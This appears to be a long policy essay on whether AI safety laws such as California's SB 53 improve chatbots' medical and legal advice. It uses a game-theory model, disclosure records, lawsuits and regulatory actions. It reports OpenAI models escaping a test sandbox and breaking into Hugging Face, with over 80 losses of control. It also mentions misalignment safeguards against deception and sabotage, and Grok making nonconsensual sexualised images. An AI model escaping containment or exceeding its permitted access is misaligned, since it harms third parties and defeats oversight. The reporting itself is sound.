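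The state laws now in force combine a threshold for the model's computing with one for the company's revenue. New York's original RAISE Act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Companies often use small, cheap models to serve free users, so the change may matter more to patients than to people worried about catastrophes.

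### A game between two companies

Most of this debate is about who is best placed to prevent harm. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, July 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari instead study how each company will respond once it knows what the law requires of the other. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will decide.

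In the game, a generalist, G, makes a general-purpose model, and a domain specialist, D, adapts it for a particular use such as health care. (This D is unrelated to the *D* for new harm in the earlier formula.) The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for G, D, both or neither. G then invests in the model, and D sees the result and builds on it. Finally, the two companies share the revenue from the product. If either company expects to lose money, it can withdraw, and then both get nothing.

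Each player chooses two quantities, performance (α) and safety (β). G brings the model to performance α₀ and safety β₀. D can raise these to α₁ and β₁ but can't lower them. The payoffs are:

G's payoff = δ(*p*α₁ + *q*β₁) − (*a*α₀² + 2*k*α₀β₀ + *b*β₀²)

D's payoff = (1 − δ)(*p*α₁ + *q*β₁) − (*a*(α₁ − α₀)² + 2*k*(α₁ − α₀)(β₁ − β₀) + *b*(β₁ − β₀)²)

The first term in each line is revenue and the second is cost. Customers pay *p* for each unit of performance in the finished product and *q* for each unit of safety. G gets a share δ of the revenue, between 0 and 1, and D gets the rest. Each company has its own values of *a*, *b* and *k*. The values of *a* and *b* set how expensive it is to add performance and safety, and the squares mean that each further unit costs more than the one before. The interaction *k* is negative if work on performance makes safety cheaper, positive if it makes safety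 more expensive, and zero if the two don't affect each other.

A floor on G sets a minimum for β₀, and a floor on D sets a minimum for β₁, the safety level of the finished product. The work of either company counts toward the floor on D, and D pays only for what it adds to G's work. G can therefore do less and leave D to make up the difference.

### The simple case

In Laufer and colleagues' basic example, *a* and *b* are 1 for both companies, *k* is 0, *p* and *q* are 1, and δ is 0.5. Performance and safety are then separate decisions. In every example below, each company adds 0.25 to performance and makes 0.1875 from it, so only safety changes.

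With no rule, each extra unit of safety earns D 0.5. Adding an amount *x* costs *x*², so adding slightly more costs about 2*x* per unit. D stops when 2*x* equals 0.5, at *x* = 0.25. G knows that D will add 0.25 whatever G does. G faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company makes 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety, and together they make 0.375.

Now suppose the regulator puts a safety floor of 0.4 on D alone, below the 0.5 the product already reaches. If G keeps investing 0.25, nothing changes and it still makes 0.1875 from safety. But if G invests nothing, D has to raise safety from 0 to 0.4 to comply. G then gets half the resulting revenue, which is 0.2, at no cost. Since 0.2 is more than 0.1875, G stops investing in safety.

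G does best by putting no effort into safety. Any effort below 0.15 is wasted, because D will raise final safety to exactly 0.4 anyway. From 0.15 upwards, D adds its usual 0.25, as it would without the rule, and G can make at most 0.1875, which is less than it makes at zero. D still makes 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04 from safety and 0.1875 from performance, so it takes part. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though both companies obey the law.

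The floor assures G that D will do at least the required amount of safety work. Without it, D would stop at 0.25 if G did nothing, and G would lose revenue. With it, G gains by cutting its own safety work when half the floor exceeds 0.1875, that is, when the floor is above 0.375. Floors on D between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore make the product less safe. Lower floors have no effect, and at 0.5 or more the product is at least as safe as before.

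| Safety floor | G's safety | D adds | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 on D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| 0.1 on G and 0.4 on D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3775 | 0.2975 |
| 0.6 on D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| 0.4 on G | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.3525 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 on G and 1 on D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

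A very low safety floor on G does not prevent the damage. With a floor of 0.1 on G and 0.4 on D, G does only the minimum, which still earns it slightly more than its old effort did. A strict floor on D alone raises safety, but D bears the whole cost. At a floor of 0.6, D's payoff drops by about two-thirds while G's rises. Above 0.75, D would lose money and withdraw unless G did some of the work.

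A floor of 0.4 on G alone raises final safety to 0.65, because G has to invest 0.4 and D adds its usual 0.25. G earns a little less than with no rule, and D earns more.

The last row shows the best outcome for the two companies together. G invests 0.5 in safety, D adds 0.5, and each makes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25 from safety and 0.1875 from performance, for a total of 0.4375. Both prefer this to having no rule, but neither can reach it alone. If G invested 0.5 voluntarily, D would still add only 0.25, because D gets half the revenue from extra safety and pays the full cost of adding it. G's payoff would then fall to 0.3125. With floors on both companies, each can believe the other's promise to invest 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device.

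### How general the result is

The simple case is one choice of numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on D alone backfires for any quadratic costs of the form above, provided that δ is strictly between 0 and 1 and that, for each company,

*k* < √(*ab*), *k* < *aq*/*p* and *k* < *bp*/*q*.

The first condition rules out cases where the costs of safety and performance affect each other so strongly that a company's best plan is an extreme one. The other two ensure that work on either quality doesn't make the other so expensive that the company would drop one of them. Under all three conditions, market incentives alone would lead both companies to invest in both qualities. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it, so there would be no voluntary investment for a safety floor to undermine.

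A floor on D backfires when it is set slightly below the final safety level the product would reach with no rule. The published theorem has the symbol for G's own unregulated level instead, but the simple case shows that this can't be right. There, it would mean a floor just under 0.25, which would change nothing because D adds 0.25 even if G does nothing. The proof in an earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), uses the final level. It also shows that a floor at or above that level can't backfire, because a product that meets it is at least as safe as before.

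A second theorem shows that if *k* is also not too far below zero, floors slightly above both companies' unregulated levels raise both payoffs.

In the game, regulation does not backfire when it targets only G. A minimum safety level below what G already provides changes nothing, and a higher one makes G do more while D still adds to whatever it receives. This result depends on the assumption that D's costs reflect only the safety it adds, not the level G has already reached. A hospital might instead check a model's answers less often because the model is safer, and a duty on the developer would then achieve less than it does in the game.

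Laufer and colleagues ran 49,686 simulated games in which the companies could bargain over how to split the revenue once they knew the rule. Some rules still reduced safety, but only in a small set of cases and by modest amounts. The researchers also suggest that competition between model makers could reduce the problem, because a specialist could switch to a developer that had invested in safety. A hospital that can switch between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has that option, if it can tell which model is safer.

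News coverage dropped most of these limits. Yildirim (2026) explains that the danger lies in regulating only the downstream companies, but the article's headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, extends the claim to all weak regulation. In the game, a weak rule on the developer alone is at worst useless.

Laufer and colleagues say that their results show what can happen in the game and don't measure the effect of any policy. They offer comparisons instead of data. One is to Amazon, which denies liability for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors, although investigations found that its own policies put those contractors under pressure. Amazon resembles G in that the duty falls on someone else, but the comparison doesn't show that the duty backfired, meaning that safety would have been better without it.

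### One model, several professions

The theorems cover one specialist, but a general-purpose model serves many. Under Laufer and colleagues' payoffs, G can collect a share of revenue from each product. Suppose G supplies one company that gives medical advice and another that gives legal advice, with the same simple numbers as before.

With no rule, G earns from both products and invests 0.5 in safety. Each specialist adds 0.25, so both products reach 0.75. If a legislature requires the medical product to reach at least 0.9, that product will be at 0.9 whatever G invests. Investing in safety then earns G extra revenue only from the legal product, so G cuts its investment to 0.25. The medical product improves from 0.75 to 0.9, but the legal product falls to 0.5. Requiring G to invest at least 0.6 would have raised both products to 0.85.

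A rule on one profession's tools can leave another profession's clients worse off, which is the game's strongest argument for a developer-level rule on medical and legal advice. The argument assumes that all of G's safety work helps in every field. Some of it does, such as training a model to admit that it doesn't know. But OpenAI's work with physicians mainly improves health answers, and a developer could cut back on that without affecting people who ask for help fighting an eviction.

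### Which kind of safety

In the game, safety is a single quantity, so requiring a minimum level of safety automatically makes medical advice safer. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover catastrophic risk, and a company could do excellent work to stop its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons without improving its answers about asthma.

The equations can still help if their variables are redefined. Laufer and colleagues note that the two attributes could be any pair that customers value and a regulator treats differently. For example, β could stand for protection against catastrophe, which the law covers, and α for the accuracy of medical and legal answers, which it does not. The effect of a catastrophic-risk rule on patients would then depend on *k*, the interaction between the two kinds of work.

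In the simple case with a floor of 0.4 on G's protection against catastrophe, G's investment in accuracy stays at 0.25 if *k* is 0. If work on accuracy and work on protection compete for the same staff and computing, and *k* is 0.2 (an invented value), that investment falls from about 0.21 to 0.17. If the two kinds of work help each other and *k* is −0.2, it rises from about 0.31 to 0.33. So the rule could slightly help or hurt patients, depending on the sign of *k*.

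Nobody has measured *k*. Training a model to be honest could plausibly serve both purposes, which would make *k* negative. But storing a model's weights securely does nothing for a patient, and it uses money that could be spent on other work. The mixed results for Claude Opus 5 don't settle the question.

### Duties that set no floor

A floor in the game is a level of safety that the regulator chooses and enforces. The state laws instead mostly require reporting and disclosure, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* describes for California and New York, and each developer decides what its own safety framework promises. In the simple case, G could promise the 0.25 it was going to invest anyway, and final safety would stay at 0.5. The Illinois audit would check that G kept its promise but wouldn't require it to promise more.

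On this reading, the current state laws do not change the quality of medical advice. In the game, a law can backfire only if it guarantees that someone else will fill the gap, and a transparency report does not guarantee that.

Disclosure could still help if it let customers see which products were safer, because they might then pay more for safety, which would raise *q*. With *q* at 1.2 instead of 1, each company would invest 0.3 and final safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 without any floor. But a hospital choosing a model for its symptom checker would need to see triage errors, and the reports that the state laws require cover catastrophic risk.

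The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks comes closer to setting a minimum safety standard, because the AI Office can act against a model it finds too risky. However, the duty may not cover medical answers.

### When the developer runs the chatbot

In Bowen Wan's case, G and D were the same company, as they are for anyone who uses a developer's own chatbot. The free-riding in the game then disappears, because one company keeps all the revenue and pays all the costs. With the simple numbers, it would invest 0.5 at each stage and reach a final safety of 1 without any rule.

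That is hard to reconcile with what happened to Wan, or with the April 2025 update that flattered users. The likely weak point is *q*, the amount customers will pay for safety. In the game, customers see how safe a product is and reward safety. A person who asks about a drug interaction usually can't judge the answer, and some people prefer an agreeable answer to a safe one. If *q* were 0.2, the combined company would invest 0.1 at each stage, and the product's safety would stop at 0.2. A floor of 0.4 would then double it. A floor could not backfire, because one below 0.2 would change nothing.

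The payoffs also leave out harm to users. The two companies bear the cost of safety work and any lost revenue, but not the harm from a seizure or an eviction. Courts can make them pay for some of that harm. If courts don't, even the outcome that is best for both companies may be less safe than their users would choose.

The case for regulating developers is different for two kinds of product. When developers run a chatbot themselves, as with ChatGPT, there is only one company to regulate, and a minimum safety standard is useful if customers can't recognise safe advice. When a hospital's symptom checker or a tenants' rights assistant runs on a model rented from a developer, it matters which company the rule covers. A legislature that regulates only the hospital or the start-up should set the standard above what their products already achieve, so it needs to know how safe they are. If it can't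 find that out, a duty on the developer is the safer choice, provided the duty covers the kind of answer the product gives.

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would let states regulate only the use of AI for three years, so they could set minimum safety standards only for deployers. The game predicts that a strict state standard for medical chatbots would still make them safer but leave deployers worse off, and that a slightly too lenient one would make the chatbots less safe. The game also assumes that the deployer can fix whatever the developer leaves undone. A small company that rents a model can add warnings and filters, but it can do little to correct a fault from training, and its changes may unknowingly weaken the developer's safeguards.

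A researcher testing whether any real law has this effect would need to know how much a developer spent on the safety of medical or legal answers before and after a rule on its customers came into force. The state laws do not require developers to publish those figures.

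## What the first year of reporting and disclosure shows

A duty to publish or report could improve chatbot advice through its effects on reputations, employees and journalists, even if it sets no standard. The game-theoretic model of a developer and a deployer leaves these out, and in that model, a law that only makes the developer publish its own promises changes nothing.

No law makes developers publish their chatbots' error rates on drug doses. If one did, companies would have to run the test, and they might then find errors and fix them. A regulator with figures from several companies would learn which errors are common and what standard would be realistic. Researchers and journalists could compare each company's conduct with its promises. An employee who knew a figure was false could challenge a specific statement, with less to fear if the law protected whistleblowers. The state could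 also punish a company for publishing a false figure, and it is easier to prove that a figure is false than that a wrong dose killed someone.

Public comparison may work, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. But all of these effects depend on the published material covering medical or legal answers. The only American record of reporting and disclosure so far comes from California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026.

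### What developers have published

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (which makes Grok) all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute says these frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

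Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A minority also address harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation, so a developer can choose to include more ordinary harms in its framework. The report does not list medical or legal advice among the subjects covered.

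Developers say more about health in the system cards and other documents they publish with new models. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both report HealthBench scores. But SB 53 doesn't require those scores, and OpenAI was already reporting them in 2025, so they can't be credited to the law. The companies could also stop publishing them without breaking it. There is less information about legal advice, since OpenAI's August test mixed legal prompts with medical and financial ones.

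Even a promise about medical advice would be of limited use if the company could quietly drop it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the new version of their framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, and checked whether readers would learn what had changed from the company's own account.

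Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' accounts properly identified about 36% of material changes and left out 30%. They mentioned the other 34% only vaguely, for instance by naming the subject without saying whether the commitment had become stricter or looser. If vague mentions count as omissions, companies left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

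These figures don't measure the effect of SB 53, because some of the revisions predate it. The coding also involves judgment. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass, Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and no other person coded them independently. Still, the problem Zhu identifies is plain from the law's text, since a company can justify changing its framework without listing what it changed.

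For example, changes to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy are easier to check than changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording on updates closely follows California's statute. For the voluntary policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit in each revision since version 2.2. The framework lists changes for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every change, which would take them little effort.

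### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

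The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have added them before the release. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which were only voluntary promises a year earlier, so the group could allege a breach of the law.

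OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in the company's tests and that internal experts agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

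OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so the defence depends on tests it calls proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and ten months later no penalty under SB 53 has become public. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models used at large scale inside the company.

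The complaint showed that outsiders could compare a published promise with a product within days, and it made OpenAI explain publicly how it interpreted the promise. But OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. Developers can be fined for breaking a precise promise but probably not a vague one, so the law gives them a reason to be vague. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Under the law, a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

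The fine is also small. The California Legislature's cap for a single violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined. But a court could find several violations, and the publicity may hurt a company more than the fine.

Promises about medical advice could be disputed in the same way. If a developer promised to refer users to a doctor "where appropriate", the attorney general would have to show that a referral was appropriate in a particular conversation, judged by guidance the developer had written.

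### An attack nobody had to report

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, the models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to tell California because the attack injured nobody and began in a safety test.

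The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI disclosed its part days later and said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November under unfair competition and public nuisance law, OpenAI later told the state's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report those episodes if they injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk.

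A definition of incidents based on severe outcomes misses most of the failures that precede them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares how reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries handle near misses and where they set the threshold for mandatory reports. The medical equivalent of the Hugging Face attack would be a chatbot telling a man having a heart attack to rest at home, and his wife calling an ambulance anyway. Nobody has to report that answer, even though it may kill the next person who gets it.

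Near misses in medicine are also less likely to be discovered than the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company could see for itself. Patients often don't notice a wrong answer, so regulators would depend more on what developers look for and report.

California's government responded quickly to the attack. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of widening the list of reportable incidents, placing outside evaluators in AI companies and requiring independent checks of their safety frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Some of these ideas were in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. In the same month as the order, he signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent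 audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Newsom's expert panel proposed in November to shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, license auditors and possibly have the state assign them to companies. The panel also proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Protection for staff had been contentious since the law passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill that narrowed who qualified.

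The panel considered only catastrophic risk. Its members argue that licensed auditors who test for catastrophes will make it easier to test models for other harms later. This is plausible because an auditor with access to a model and the right to publish could also examine its triage advice. But even if the legislature adopted every proposal, developers would not have to test for wrong doses or report them.

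### Safety and transparency scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* allows a rough comparison of companies' scores before and after the law. A panel of AI researchers and governance experts grades each company, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. The first column of scores comes from the 2025 index.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 | Score and grade, July 2026 |
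|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | 0.47 (F) |

The average score for the five American companies was 1.76 in July 2025 and 1.78 a year later. Four of them improved, but a fall in xAI's score cancelled most of the gain. The scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek, Chinese companies over which California has much less power, rose by 0.26 and 0.10, similar to the gains of the four American companies that improved. So the index shows no clear effect of the law.

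The institute's grades could easily miss a small effect of SB 53. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months after the law took effect. The reviewers choose their own weights, and the indicators change between editions. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year, which suggests that the grades move considerably for reasons unrelated to California.

Contrary to SB 53's purpose, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The law may have contributed, because a company has more reason to withdraw a promise once it can be fined for breaking it. But some of the companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do, which suggests that competition could explain the changes without the law.

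*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford, came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it gives only a baseline. It scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Part of the fall in the average may be due to changes in the index, which revised its criteria that year and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. A legal duty is such an incentive, so a later edition with the same criteria could show whether SB 53 raised the scores of the companies it binds.

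A patient would learn little from either index. The Future of Life Institute's section on current harms has nine indicators, including user privacy, watermarking and several general safety benchmarks. None is devoted to medical or legal advice, so a developer could halve its chatbot's triage errors without changing its grade. The closest indicator, added in 2026, covers how companies respond to harm that their systems have allegedly caused.

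### What will become visible in 2027

Nobody outside California's government and the companies knows how many incidents developers have reported. Developers file reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin the same day.

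The first summary may be hard to interpret. If it contains no incidents, developers may have had none, failed to notice them, or noticed them and decided that they fell outside the definition. The Hugging Face attack shows that the last is possible. A rise in incidents in later years could mean more dangerous models, more honest companies or, if the legislature acts on the panel's advice, a wider definition. The state could make the numbers more useful by publishing how many reports it received from the public and what they concerned, including those it judged outside the law. If grieving families have been writing in about medical advice, that would at least suggest demand for a rule.

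The whistleblower reports may be more informative, because an employee can describe a company's practices before anyone gets hurt. But few are likely to concern health answers, because the law protects only some whistleblowers.

### Whether a weak law is a useful first step

Supporters of SB 53 see its modesty as a virtue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. It recommends trusting companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving the state ways to verify it. The report calls the law "a critical first step" that will inform later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws. Several of the writers know the companies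 and the regulator closely, and one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

Michael Dickens wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but he also supports weak laws, with less enthusiasm. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) argues that they may reveal alarming behaviour and make legislators more willing to pass strong rules later. Backing SB 53 also had little downside for campaigners, because it wasn't competing with a stronger bill. His concern is human extinction, but the reasoning also applies to chatbot advice. A state that already has a reporting office and a register of auditors could extend them to medical errors more easily than it could create them from scratch.

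The first argument against SB 53 is that evidence it was supposed to produce has come from sources other than the reports it requires. The most important disclosure so far about a developer's safety failures came from the company its models attacked, and the figure of more than 80 episodes came from an investigation by the attorney general. The law may have produced useful confidential reports, but the public can't judge that yet.

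A weak law can also make a stronger one less likely. Dickens calls this regulation fatigue, in which legislators ask why they need more rules if they already have some. He found no firm evidence either way. The best study he could find was a 1983 meta-analysis of whether people who agree to a small request are then more likely to agree to a larger one. Its results were mixed, and it covered individuals, not legislatures. The state examples are also mixed. New York replaced a stricter bill with a near copy of California's, while Illinois took California's text and added an audit.

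Business groups raised a different objection when Newsom signed the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the law makes developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The industry has an interest in fewer rules of either kind, and the risks look less hypothetical after the July attack. But the complaint about priorities is fair, because work on catastrophic risk may take staff away from work on health answers (a positive *k* in the game).

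Whether SB 53 proves to be a first step towards protecting people who ask chatbots for advice depends on what later rules cover. California is moving towards stronger rules on catastrophic risk, seemingly more because of the July attack than because of anything learned through the law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong and that the work isn't finished. An amendment requiring developers to report serious injury or loss from a chatbot's advice would be useful to patients and tenants, but Newsom's panel did not propose one.

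## What changed when developers were sued, investigated or ordered to act

California's developer law had no visible effect on medical or legal answers in its first eleven months. Other authorities have pressed developers about particular outputs, such as political answers in China and sexualised images on X, and the developers usually changed their products, sometimes within days. The effect of any one action is hard to measure, because developers tended to face several pressures at once and outsiders could rarely count bad outputs before and after.

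### China's refusal targets

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to assess its safety and register it with the internet regulator. A technical standard from early 2024, TC260-003, set numerical requirements for the assessment. The company had to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In random samples from the two sets, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. At least 90% of a further sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. A national standard with a similar test replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

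The questions the model should refuse concern politics and discrimination. It should answer questions about health, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss illness. For medical information services, the standard also counts an answer as unsafe if it seriously contradicts scientific knowledge. Neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act sets figures like these.

In a 2026 comparison, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones when asked in English, so censored Chinese training text probably isn't the whole explanation.

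This comparison can't isolate the effect of the 2024 standard. Chinese internet companies censored political content long before it, and other laws would have pushed them to train refusals anyway. But the gap is large, and it appears on the subjects listed in the rules.

The same models were not cautious in general. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI models, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The office has an interest in American models doing well, and DeepSeek may spend less on safety. Neither study examined how well the models advise patients. The companies run the medical part of the Chinese test themselves, so the part of the rule closest to consumer harm is the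 hardest for outsiders to judge.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then reopened it on 28 April after the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. By then OpenAI had published fuller privacy notices, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and added an age question for Italian users.

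The order very probably caused these changes, because OpenAI made them to meet a published list of requirements while its service was closed. The changes did not make ChatGPT's answers more accurate. The Garante had asked for a way to correct false statements about people, but OpenAI said this was technically impossible and offered a form for requesting deletion instead.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what people lost when ChatGPT was suddenly blocked in Italy. Output from Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round the block rose. If a law made chatbots refuse medical questions, some users would probably look for ways round it too.

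In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The company called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, and said it would appeal.

### Limits on Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. California opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action on 23 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

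X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested this with photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, even though the reporters often told it that the person had not consented. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

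Grok was posting far fewer of the images publicly, but it still made them in private. Because so many governments acted in the same fortnight, nobody can credit the change to one of them, and the Reuters test was too small to show whether the drop from 82% to 67% was real. Still, the improvement was clearest where regulators and journalists could see it, whereas bad medical advice happens almost entirely in private conversations.

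### Character.AI and ChatGPT for teenagers

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, and its biggest problems have involved children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots that had sexualised conversations with minors, and in September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry. In October Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and introduce age checks.

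Character.AI restricted who could use its product by age, so adults got the same characters as before. The restriction can protect a child only if the age check works. Kentucky sued the company in early 2026, after the restriction took effect, and alleges that users can easily bypass its age checks and filters, according to Bloomberg Government. Some of the conduct in the complaint predates the restriction, so the suit doesn't show that the restriction failed. The complaint also alleges that characters carried labels such as "doctor" and "therapist", a practice that licensing authorities have pursued separately.

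OpenAI made its changes for teenagers after a longer run of pressure. Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their 16-year-old son plan his suicide. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board about children's use of the chatbot. They had unusual leverage because they were also reviewing the company's financial and governance changes (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). OpenAI launched parental controls that month, and by 24 September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by its response (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

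In October OpenAI reported that retraining had cut bad replies about mental health by 39 to 52%, by its clinicians' count. This is the best-measured improvement in a chatbot's answers to follow a lawsuit about the same harm. But OpenAI had announced its work with doctors on such conversations in early August, three weeks before the Raines sued, so the suit can at most have sped up that work. In December the company added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec.

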